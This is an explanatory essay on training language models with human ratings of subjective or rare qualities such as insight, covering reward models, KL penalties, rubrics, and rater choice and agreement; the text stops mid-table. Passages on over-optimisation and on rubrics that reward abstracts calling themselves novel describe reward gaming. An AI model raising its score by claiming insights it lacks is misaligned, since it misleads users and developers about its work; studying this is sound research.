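# Training Language Models on Human Ratings of Subjective or Rare Qualities

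## How human ratings train a model, and why some qualities are hard to teach this way

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare the model's outputs. Engineers train a second model to predict those comparisons, then train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Developers use RLHF mostly where they have no answer key. They can check whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests, but they have no comparable check for tone or clarity. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert illustrates this by showing two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different model, and asking which is better.

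RLHF works well when raters can tell a good output from a poor one. Insight, originality and literary merit are harder to teach this way. For example, a model might answer open questions, such as why a reform failed or what could explain a puzzling experimental result. Most of its answers are competent but forgettable, and about 1 in 100 contains an insight that specialists would value. Its developers want to raise that share.

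### From comparisons to scores

Training starts from a reference model, a language model that already answers tolerably well, usually because its developers have tuned it on good examples. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual next steps. For each pairwise comparison, the developers sample two answers to a prompt from the reference model, and a rater marks the better one. They collect the chosen and rejected answers from many prompts into a dataset and fit a reward model to it. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and answer. Finally, the developers train the language model, from here on called the policy, to write answers that get high numbers.

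Raters could score each answer out of ten instead of comparing answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that comparisons were easier for people to make in some domains and just as useful for learning what they prefer. According to Lambert, almost everyone now trains on comparisons and keeps any ratings as supplementary data.

A comparison only records who won, so something has to turn wins into scores. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

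P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Chess ratings also use the difference between two players' points to calculate the odds of a win. Engineers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

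The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a given prompt would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. They can be used to predict which of two answers to the same prompt raters are likely to prefer, but not to tell whether either answer is good.

### Reward minus β times KL

A policy that trained on the score alone would end up giving the top-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because any probability left on a second-best answer lowers the average. So developers charge the policy for moving away from the reference model. For each prompt, it maximises

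average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y is an output, π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute it, take the policy's own outputs, ask how many times more probable the policy makes each one than the reference model does, and average the logarithms of those ratios. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets the price of each unit of drift. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the charge: it keeps the policy near the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate, and it guards against mode collapse, the loss of variety that leaves a model giving nearly the same answer again and again.

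The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and dividing by the total, Z, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, given in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), rewrites the objective as a constant, β log Z, minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution above. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when the policy matches that distribution.

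In words, training takes the probability that each output had at the start and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A large β keeps the factors close to 1 and the policy close to where it began, while a small β lets modest differences in score swamp the starting probabilities. Suppose that in the case of the open questions the reward model gives every insightful answer exactly one point more than every other answer. The formula then gives these shares:

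| β | Factor on an insightful answer | Share of answers with an insight |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 99.6% |

On these figures, a small β would be the obvious choice if the scores were right. But a real reward model makes mistakes, and a small β amplifies those too, which can lead to over-optimisation. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert describes runs in which the training reward keeps climbing while other measures of quality peak and then decline.

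The formula also implies that this kind of training can't produce an answer the reference model would never write, because that answer's probability is zero and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. Two answers with equal scores keep their original relative odds, so if the reward model's scores don't reflect insight, insightful answers will remain as rare among answers with the same score as they were before training.

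### PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-n

Training only approximates the ideal solution, and several methods can do this. Early RLHF typically used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and makes the better ones more probable in small steps. PPO normally needs a critic, an additional network that estimates the expected reward, to measure whether an answer did better or worse than usual.

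Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each question and uses their scores as the baseline, so it needs no critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm, using groups of 64 and a β of 0.04. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using it on a far larger model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to express an answer's score as β times the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so the policy can train directly on the raters' pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler and more stable training. In its basic form, though, DPO learns only from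 pairs collected beforehand.

Best-of-n does not train the policy. The developers draw n answers from the reference model and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the chosen answer outscores a single draw from the reference model at most n/(n+1) of the time, and that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model is at most log n − (n−1)/n. Earlier papers had treated this KL bound as the exact value. For n = 64, the limits are a win rate of 98.5% and a KL divergence of about 3.2.

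All of these methods are limited by how often the model produces good answers. If 1 answer in 100 contains an insight, a sample of 64 includes at least one such answer only 47% of the time. In the other samples, GRPO only compares ordinary answers with each other, and best-of-n picks the best of them. *DeepSeekMath* reported a related pattern in mathematics. Its reinforcement learning made the model's most frequent answer right more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. The paper attributed this to training promoting correct answers that the model could already produce. The model had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on a narrow range of problems, so the result is a reason for caution but may not hold in general.

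### How the method developed

Three papers trace the method's development. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs using contractors' choices between pairs of clips. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and contractors spent three to five seconds on each pair. Half an hour to five hours of feedback was enough for most tasks, and about an hour was enough for a new behaviour such as a backflip. The feedback covered less than 1% of what the programs did. Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to written summaries in 2020. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to make a general language model follow instructions, giving raters pages of guidance on how to rank answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Besides DPO and GRPO, the main additions since then are new ways to produce the score. Developers now often check outputs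 against a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. Many also use generative reward models, which write a verdict as text, sometimes after reasoning about it, while the older scalar reward model gives only a number. Rubrics were used for safety as early as 2023, when Rafailov and colleagues described language models that labelled pairs of outputs for harmlessness, with a text rubric as their main human guidance.

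### Four reasons a quality can be hard to rate

These methods take the comparisons as given, but the comparisons are often unreliable. Korbak and colleagues note that two raters agreed 68% of the time in the work on summaries and 72% in the work on instructions. If every pair were equally hard and the raters chose independently, 68% agreement would mean that each rater picked the more popular answer 80% of the time, which implies a score gap of about 1.4. That gap is plenty to train on. But an agreement rate does not show why raters disagree or whether they are right when they agree, and for a quality like insight, the remedy depends on why they disagree.

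Some qualities are subjective, so competent raters can disagree about them. An economist may find an answer about a failed reform illuminating while a historian finds it familiar, and neither is mistaken. The Bradley-Terry formula can't distinguish this kind of disagreement from indifference. If half the specialists firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, the fitted gap between the two scores is zero, just as it would be if nobody could tell the answers apart. Collecting more ratings from the same people won't change that. It helps more to record who gave each rating, and then either decide whose judgement should count for the purpose or fit separate scores for separate groups. Lambert still lists whether disagreement is noise or signal as an open question about preference data.

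Raters can agree on a tacit quality without being able to say why. A panel of editors might pick the same essay and then offer vague or conflicting reasons. Pairwise comparison works well here because a reward model needs only the editors' choices. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks in which people can recognise the behaviour they want but not demonstrate it, and they chose the backflip partly because it was unclear how to write a reward for it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy raised the same difficulty when he asked how to give an objective reward for telling a joke (quoted in Willison, 2024). The remedy is to collect more examples of what people choose. Written criteria are riskier because they miss whatever part of the shared preference a model could learn from examples but nobody has put into words (the articulability gap).

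Rare qualities are hard to teach even when the raters are excellent. Two randomly drawn answers to an open question include at least one insight about 2% of the time, so 10,000 comparisons contain roughly 200 that could teach a reward model anything about insight. The model could predict the other 9,800 from clarity, length and tone, and achieve good accuracy without learning to detect insight. Better instructions or better raters would change little, so developers have to change what the raters see, either by searching the model's outputs for promising candidates before anyone rates them or by bringing in good examples from elsewhere.

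Finally, raters may not know enough to tell an insight from a fluent remark that only sounds like one. The usual case for RLHF rests on the claim, which Lambert also makes, that judging is far easier than writing. That holds for goldfish poems, but it is much less safe for a novel argument in a technical field, where checking the argument may take as much knowledge as producing it. Karpathy, in the same passage, called the reward model "just a vibe check", a stand-in for what looks good to people. Raters may agree with one another because the same polish misleads them all, so a high agreement rate doesn't show that they are right. Larger panels don't reliably help either. If three raters judge independently and each picks the better answer 60% of the time, their majority picks it 65% of the time, but if plausible nonsense lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 35%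 of the time. Fixing this requires information that the raters lack. Specialists may have it, or ordinary raters may get it with enough time and the means to check a claim. For some questions, the only option is to wait and see how an idea turns out.

A single quality can have several of these problems at once, and then the order in which they are fixed matters. Insight in open answers is rare by assumption, but finding more insightful answers to show raters makes things worse if raters pick the insightful answer only 40% of the time. The reward model then learns, accurately, that raters tend to prefer the other answer. Typicality bias, the tendency to prefer the more familiar of two equally good outputs, pushes in the same direction. A 40% win rate corresponds to a score gap of −0.4. At a β of 0.1, the exact solution then reduces the share of insightful answers from 1 in 100 to about 1 in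 5,700.

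## Deciding whether to give raters written criteria

Before collecting ratings, developers can choose to ask raters for an overall preference, such as which of two answers is better or more insightful. Or they can write down what makes an answer insightful and ask whether each answer fits. With written criteria, raters know what the developers want, and developers can see afterwards why an answer scored well. Written criteria also make it easy to hand the scoring to a judge model, a general language model that rates outputs without special training for the job. The drawback is the articulability gap, which means that training on the written criteria doesn't reward the policy for keeping qualities they leave out.

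### Turning a definition into a score

Psychologists usually define creativity as novelty combined with value, and *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) describes both as necessary. Novelty alone is a poor guide to creativity. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) examined expressions whose exact wording rarely occurs in collections of trillions of words, and expert readers found only about 9% of the most unusual ones creative.

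Novelty also needs a point of comparison. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. *Creative Priming* (2026) studies ideas that are new to the model, and measures novelty as a response's distance from a reference set of other responses. It argues that Boden's distinction matters less as models absorb more of what people know. The distinction still matters for insight, because an answer can differ from what the model usually writes and still appear in standard textbooks. For the open questions in the earlier example, it makes sense to compare answers with what a specialist would expect to read.

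Value is sometimes easy to check. In the automated research that *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* studies, a model proposes a change to some code, and the change stays only if it improves the result. There is no such test for an explanation of why a reform failed, so a rubric has to list signs of value instead. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) is a useful source of these signs. It breaks novelty into standards such as rarity, surprise and combination, and usefulness into standards such as feasibility and functionality.

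A rubric then attaches a weight to each criterion and adds up the results:

r = Σ w_k · s_k

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and s_k is the answer's score on it. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), which applies this formula to image tasks, allows scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. Its judge model scores every criterion three times, and the median counts. A small rubric for insight might look like this, with three invented answers to the question about the reform:

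| Criterion | Weight | Usual answer | Insightful answer | Original but wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an explanation that specialists would not expect | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Accounts for facts that the usual explanation leaves out | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Fits the known evidence | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Is easy for a non-specialist to follow | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total out of 10 | | 4.5 | 8.5 | 5 |

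The insightful answer scores highest, but the original falsehood outscores the sound, ordinary answer. A weighted sum lets novelty make up for missing value, which contradicts the definition. Multiplying the novelty score by the share of points earned on the two value criteria solves this, giving the insightful answer 0.8 and the other two zero. The developers could also reject any answer that conflicts with the evidence before scoring the rest.

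### Measuring what the criteria leave out

Better ways of combining scores can't make up for a criterion missing from the list. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such lists miss, using 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts. The dataset contains 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements are recorded choices that people made for their own reasons. Some are gatekeepers' decisions, such as a conference accepting a paper. Others are experts' selections from a pool, such as prizes, or crowd votes, such as upvotes and citations.

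For each task the researchers built up to three predictors of the recorded choice:

- The verifiable model uses only programs. For a code change, a program might count the tests that go from failing to passing.
- The articulated model uses programs and written criteria, which a judge model scores after reading the whole text. One criterion for stories is whether the rhythm holds when someone reads them aloud.
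- The full model is a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the texts and the choices themselves. The researchers trained one version on the text alone and another that also received the criterion scores, and used whichever did better.

In principle, each predictor has access to at least as much information as the one before it. A program is a special case of a written description, and a description can't contain more information about the choices than the data it came from.

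The researchers compared the predictors by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly drawn successful text above a randomly drawn unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The articulability gap is the full model's AUC minus the articulated model's. To compare tasks, the researchers divided this gap by the shared preference, which is the full model's AUC minus 0.5 and represents the part of the preference that the full model can predict. If the full model reaches 0.80 and the articulated model reaches 0.70, the gap is 0.10 out of 0.30, or a third.

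A gap could mean that the researchers had missed some good criteria. They searched in rounds, with language models proposing criteria from examples and from the cases that the current list got wrong. They then estimated the value of the missing criteria with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. If a share μ of the last round's proposals were new, and the search had raised the AUC by G, the missing criteria should add at most G · μ/(1 − μ). This bound assumes that the search finds the more valuable criteria first.

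The estimate is less reliable than the main text suggests. The researchers tested it by stopping searches early and comparing it with what later rounds added. The main text reports that it held at all 30 stopping points, but according to the appendix, it held at only 18, with most failures in the early rounds. Criteria from three other published search methods also added more than the estimate allowed on 10 of 13 tasks. Including those criteria and the allowance for undiscovered ones reduced the average gap on the 13 tasks from 38% of shared preference to 21%, but a gap of at least 0.01 AUC remained on 11 tasks.

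Conversely, the full model may predict success from something other than quality, such as posting time or leftover formatting. To catch such cues, the researchers shuffled the words of each text. Any criterion that still separated winners from losers must have depended on length or vocabulary. They also checked whether each suspect feature predicted success among texts of the same period, topic or length, and asked a language model whether the feature measured quality or circumstance. They then deleted the spurious cues from the texts, compared only texts that shared them, or subtracted their statistical effect from the scores. To test the procedure, they added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones, and the procedure detected it.

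Subtracting the spurious cues left the full model well above chance on 12 of 13 tasks, but above the criteria on only three. Spangher and colleagues regard the other ten as uninformative because the subtraction also removes real quality that accompanies a cue, as when a longer story is also better. That is a fair reason not to conclude that those ten gaps are false, but this check doesn't confirm them either.

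### Which preferences fit into words

Before those extra criteria, the gaps were widest in creative writing and academic peer review, at 34–39% of shared preference. They reached 26% on some mathematical tasks and 28% on some coding tasks, although developers usually treat both fields as checkable. Programs that checked whether mathematical answers were correct hardly predicted which answer the person asking would accept, with an AUC of at most 0.55.

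Criteria worked surprisingly well for humour. They captured about 85% of the shared preference in upvotes for jokes, and the strongest included how shareable a joke was and whether it misdirected the reader before a reveal. A rubric of eight criteria did nearly as well on jokes as the researchers' own bank of 74, with an AUC of 0.678 against 0.689.

Expert selections were easier to put into words than crowd votes. For academic papers, criteria captured 64% of the predictable part of prizes, 61% of acceptance decisions and 58% of citations. Across 28 tasks, the gap between the criteria and the full model also tended to grow with the number of people behind each judgement (a rank correlation of 0.46). The researchers connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, meaning norms that a group shares and that change too often for anyone to write down. However,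 these results call for caution because expert selections were hard for any model to predict. On a yearly list of the 50 best very short stories, the criteria reached only 0.605 and the full model 0.593. The full model had 1,568 stories to learn from, which may have been too few for a gap to appear.

Part of a gap can also come from mixing groups with different standards. On four Reddit communities devoted to longer posts, a single articulated model predicted moderators' removals with an AUC of 0.606. When the researchers fitted the same criteria to each community separately, the AUCs ranged from 0.696 to 0.837. Separate fits did not help on eight other tasks, so mixed standards are not a general explanation, but they are easy to check for before concluding that raters can't say what they want.

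### The case of story upvotes

The best-documented example is upvotes for stories that Reddit users wrote in response to prompts. The size of its gap depends heavily on which corrections one accepts:

| Predictor of story upvotes | AUC |
|---|---|
| Programs only | 0.609 |
| Programs and written criteria | 0.665 |
| The same, with criteria from other search methods | 0.703 |
| The same, with an allowance for undiscovered criteria | 0.712 |
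| Full model, after subtracting 70 suspect cues | 0.737 |
| Full model | 0.792 |

The criteria reached an AUC of 0.665, compared with 0.792 for the full model, a gap of 0.127, or 43% of shared preference. The gap shrinks to 0.025, about a tenth of shared preference, when the highest figure for the criteria is compared with the lowest for the full model. Adding criteria had clearly diminishing returns. Going from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at 0.668.

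Posting time and related information predicted upvotes better than the full model did, with an AUC of 0.829, and accounting for them cut one estimate of the gap from 0.097 to 0.037. Upvotes therefore depend in good part on who was online. In another test, a judge model wrote a 60-word description of each story without access to its votes. A new model trained only on these descriptions reached an AUC of 0.771, while one trained on the full text of the same 76,867 stories reached 0.802. The descriptions thus kept about 77% of the full-text model's advantage over the criteria. This suggests that most of what the checklist missed can be put into words, as long as the words describe the particular story and a trained model weighs them.

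### What readers noticed in the texts that criteria undervalued

Two annotators read 50 texts per task that scored high under the full model and low under the criteria. For 62% of the texts, they pointed to something in the text itself, usually clear writing or a twist. For another 22%, they pointed to how the text compared with others, usually its novelty. The annotators knew the criteria had undervalued these texts, so their answers are more useful as a source of ideas than as a test. An appendix also describes their reading as unfinished.

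The researchers also turned suggestions like these, most of them drafted by language models, into new criteria. The additions narrowed the gap by at most 0.025 AUC, and on several tasks they widened it. Criteria about familiarity failed most clearly. The judge model marked 99% of jokes as making a move that regular readers would find cheap or overused. It scored one text at a time, with nothing to compare it to. A rubric for insight would have the same problem with a criterion such as "specialists would not expect this". Giving the rater or judge model several ordinary answers to the same question would at least provide a comparison.

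The criteria also overrated paper abstracts that called their own work novel. Among the rejected papers they overrated, 39% used the word "novel", compared with 28% of similar rejected papers that both models scored correctly. A policy trained on such a rubric could raise its score by claiming to have insights.

### What the gap costs when a model has to choose

A difference in AUC is hard to interpret if the aim is to pick the best of several answers. Spangher and colleagues therefore calculated selection regret, which is how often the full model's top choice matched the one people had chosen, minus how often the articulated model's did.

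| Recorded choice | Criteria right | Full model right | Regret, in percentage points | Full model's wins to criteria's wins when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers: citations | 71% | 88% | 17.1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| Papers: acceptance | 67% | 78% | 10.9 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Mathematics: accepted answers | 50% | 57% | 6.7 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Papers: selection for a spotlight or talk | 53% | 59% | 6.5 | 1.3 to 1 |
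| Stories: upvotes | 67% | 73% | 6.1 | 1.5 to 1 |

Regret was positive on 13 of 16 tasks. The figures for papers add little to the AUC results, because papers don't come in natural groups and the researchers had to compare all possible pairs. The stories and mathematical answers are a real test, because each group responded to the same prompt or question. A smaller gap did not always mean less regret. For mathematical answers, acceptance had a smaller gap than votes (8% of shared preference against 26%) but more regret (6.7 points against 4.1), because regret also depends on how close the candidates are.

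The paper also argues that selecting texts by stated criteria loses the unstated part of a preference, whereas selecting by the full model doesn't lose the stated part. The evidence for this is thin. For each prompt, the researchers gathered outputs from several language models and texts written by people. They took the text that each predictor scored highest and checked where it stood in the other predictor's ranking. In the main text, the full model's top text stood at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, and the criteria's top text at only the 60th percentile of the full model's. The appendix gives 71 and 69. On mathematical answers the order reversed, at 59 and 61. The appendix adds that coarse scoring of the criteria could produce such a difference by itself. Nobody rated the generated texts, and the researchers left training a policy on either score to future work.

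Another result from the same experiment is more relevant to choosing a reward model. In the larger set of story prompts, people wrote a quarter of the candidate stories. The articulated model ranked a human story first in 74% of cases, and the full model did so in 55%. If the human stories were generally better than the small models' stories, the criteria were the better guide here. The full model was trained only on human writing, and its advantage there may not carry over to a policy's outputs.

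### What the gap does and doesn't measure

Spangher and colleagues try to rule out other explanations for the gap, but they do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge. No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, so a good editor's rubric might do better than the automatic ones.

The result also depends on the judge model. With 24 criteria for paper acceptance and prompts tuned to each judge, a model with 8 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.63 and one with 31 billion reached 0.69. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026. A stronger judge could narrow the gap with the full model, though a larger full model could widen it again. The form of the question also matters. The judge model scored 0.724 on predicting highly cited papers with criteria and 0.835 when asked directly without them, though it may have memorized some famous papers. On stories, the direct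 question did worse than the criteria.

Most importantly for this choice, these experiments gave criteria to language models, not people. Evidence about people is more scattered, but some of it supports the same conclusion. The paper's appendix quotes a 1999 study of medical examinations by Hodges and colleagues, in which experienced clinicians scored better than trainees on overall ratings but worse on checklists. Checklists give credit for completing every step, and experts often skip steps. The appendix also cites an analysis of conference reviews by Kang and colleagues (2018). Reviewers scored originality separately, but those scores had a correlation of only 0.08 with their overall recommendations, compared with 0.59 for substance.

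### Choosing a rubric, an overall preference or both

Developers can settle most of this with a small pilot. Raters first make an overall choice between two answers and then score each criterion, so that the criteria don't influence the choice. The developers can then take pairs that they did not use to set the criteria's weights, and compare how often the weighted scores predict a rater's choice with how often a second rater makes the same choice. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly collects an overall creativity score along with separate scores for qualities such as novelty, surprise and value, to find out which qualities correlate with the overall score.

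If the rubric does about as well as the second rater, the rubric is enough. A rubric is also right for requirements that should hold regardless of what raters like, such as factual accuracy. Criteria may also remain useful for longer. When Spangher and colleagues trained a full model on jokes up to 2018 and tested it on jokes from the next two years, its lead over the criteria shrank from 0.060 to 0.007. In a similar test on paper acceptance, however, the model kept most of its lead.

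If the second rater does clearly better, the raters are agreeing on something the rubric leaves out, and the reward model should learn from their overall choices. This only makes sense if the raters can recognise the quality, because if polish misleads them all, the rubric will look worse than it is.

For a quality like insight, developers will usually need both a rubric and overall comparisons. The rubric can set requirements, for example that an answer fits the evidence, and the comparisons can rank the answers that pass. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on a trillion-parameter model, already combines comparisons within groups of answers with rubrics for clarity, creativity and emotional resonance. Overall choices can also test the rubric. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates criteria from pairs that people have already judged, and refines or discards those that don't reproduce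 the original choice. *C2* (2026) trains a reward model to label each rubric as helpful or misleading before relying on it. When a rubric conflicts with a trusted rater's overall choice, developers should read the pair and look for a missing or badly weighted criterion. They should keep the overall choice as the label unless the preferred answer fails one of the requirements.

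## Choosing raters and testing whether their judgements carry information

Developers can collect overall choices from crowd workers, ordinary people trained for the task, or specialists, who cost far more. Before paying for specialists, they need to know whether specialists would choose differently. They also need to know whether a rater would make the same choice again.

### When specialists and general readers disagree

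Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had both groups judge the same texts. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by each author. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. In a second condition, the researchers trained copies of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one copy per author.

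The results below are for writing quality. The paper reports odds ratios, which make the gap look larger than it is. The specialists' odds ratio of 0.13 is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one, and corresponds to choosing the AI passage 27% of the time. Kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no more agreement than guessing would give and 1 means perfect agreement.

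| | Specialists | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI passage when the model only had instructions | 27% | 57% |
| Agreement within the group (κ) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Chose the AI passage after training on the author's books | 58% | 70% |
| Agreement within the group (κ) | 0.67 | 0.12 |

In the first condition, the two groups had opposite preferences. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would learn to favour text that specialists reject nearly three times out of four. Hiring more general readers wouldn't help, because a larger panel would only measure the same preference more precisely. General readers are cheaper, though. Specialists earned $75 for ten comparisons, while general readers earned about $15 an hour, so if a comparison takes five minutes, one specialist costs as much per hour as about six general readers.

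*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) also compared the reasons the same 28 specialists and 131 general readers gave for their choices. General readers liked passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained about the very long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a writer famous for them. Specialists wrote more, quoted more lines, and discussed the narrator's perspective, the imagery and the syntax. But after learning that a model had written some of their favourites, one specialist admitted to "looking primarily for just readability".

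The specialists' preferences may not be a good standard. They had written the human passages themselves, and because they came from similar programmes, they may share a taste for what those programmes teach. In the first condition they also tended to reject passages that AI-detection software flagged. That could reflect a dislike of machine prose or of real faults such as clichés, which accounted for about 16% of the effect. But simple prejudice can't explain the second condition, in which the software flagged only 3% of AI passages, down from 97%, and the specialists preferred the AI. The models are old, so these percentages are weak evidence of how well current models write. The difference between the groups is more relevant to choosing raters. Developers who want to please general readers should train on general readers' choices, but those who want literary merit as editors understand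 it need specialists.

Other comparisons of lay and expert readers are harder to interpret. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five datasets totalling 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict preferences from 17 measurable features, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. They grouped the readers by the features that mattered most in these models. One group, mostly lay readers, relied on readability and richness of language, and the other, mostly experts, more on themes and changes in emotion.

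However, lay readers and experts had judged different stories. One expert dataset compared AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker*, and the AI stories met far fewer of 14 creativity criteria. A lay dataset compared AI film synopses with those of average writers, and the AI synopses did better. Some of the apparent difference between lay and expert readers may therefore come from differences between the human writers.

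In a 2024 experiment by Porter and Machery, ordinary readers rated five AI poems more highly than five by well-known poets. Davis, a computer scientist rather than a poetry specialist, judged the AI poems to be poor in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng reanalysed the answers of 230 participants who rated each poem and then guessed whether a person had written it. Each extra point on the seven-point scale was associated with an 11.5-percentage-point rise in the chance of guessing "human". Participants rated poems they believed to be human more highly than poems they believed to be AI, and the gap was about as large as the effect of telling other participants who the author was.

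Raters still form beliefs about who wrote a text when its source is concealed. The reanalysis can't show whether those beliefs raised the ratings or higher ratings led to the beliefs. This matters most if developers mix human examples with the policy's outputs, since raters may then be judging the suspected author as much as the text.

### How closely specialists agree

Even the right specialists disagree, which limits how well a reward model can predict their choices. If raters choose both options equally often, a κ of 0.41 means that two specialists agree on about 70% of pairs. If all pairs are also equally hard, as in the earlier calculation for summaries, a reward model that always identified the more popular passage would match a given specialist on 82% of pairs. If specialists instead agree perfectly on some pairs and guess on the rest, the limit is 70%. A reward model that matches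 individual specialists 75% of the time may therefore have little room to improve. For the general readers, with a κ of 0.08, the limit is between 54% and 64%.

Agreement also depends on the quality being rated. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had two experts rate replies to people seeking emotional support. Their agreement (κ) was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user and 0.69 on how far it reframed the problem, but only 0.40 on endorsement, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Agreement among lay raters was between 0.08 and 0.27, but on a different measure, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A panel that is reliable on clarity may be unreliable on insight, so developers should measure agreement on each quality separately.

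Asking several language models first is a cheap way to find the difficult cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that the models labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. The experts were labelling texts rather than judging their quality, but the same approach could direct expensive specialists to the pairs that need several opinions. It wouldn't catch cases where the models and the experts make the same mistake.

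Specialists aren't always necessary. The same study found no evidence that its three careful non-expert coders disagreed with the original expert labels more than with one another. But the coders were the researchers themselves, who had more reason than most raters to take care.

Training ordinary raters is less certain to work. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), annotators spent a semester learning to label evaluative language, with homework and group discussions, but their agreement remained low. The researchers attribute this partly to the instructions, which did not specify whether implied evaluations counted. The annotators also labelled whole sentences, so the researchers could not tell which words they had reacted to. The researchers recommend asking annotators to mark the exact expression. All the annotators were non-native speakers of English, which may have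 made the task harder.

Specialists also apply different standards, which they may struggle to state. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used nine experts' scores for business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. Without examples, an 8-billion-parameter language model matched the expert's score exactly between 2% and 34% of the time, depending on the expert. Training the model on each expert's own scores improved the match for all nine. In a separate method that edited the model directly, adding an expert's stated criteria to a description of their background worsened the match for seven of the nine.

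These criteria came from real experts, so the result supports the earlier finding that written criteria miss part of a preference. The support is weak because the model was small and the experts described their criteria only after they finished scoring. The differences between the experts are another reason to record who gave each rating.

### Ratings without a preference behind them

All these comparisons assume that a rating expresses a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question this, drawing on sixty years of survey research in which people readily answered questions on which they had no opinion. They distinguish four kinds of response, which differ in how consistent they are:

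| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| No attitude | The rater has no view but answers anyway | Different answers to the same item on different occasions |
| Constructed on the spot | The rater forms a view from whatever stands out at the time | Different answers when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't |
| Artefact of measurement | The rater misreads the task or takes a shortcut | A different choice when the two outputs swap places, or high scores for obvious failures |
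| Real preference | The rater has a view, though perhaps not a firm one | Stable answers that fit the rater's answers to related items |

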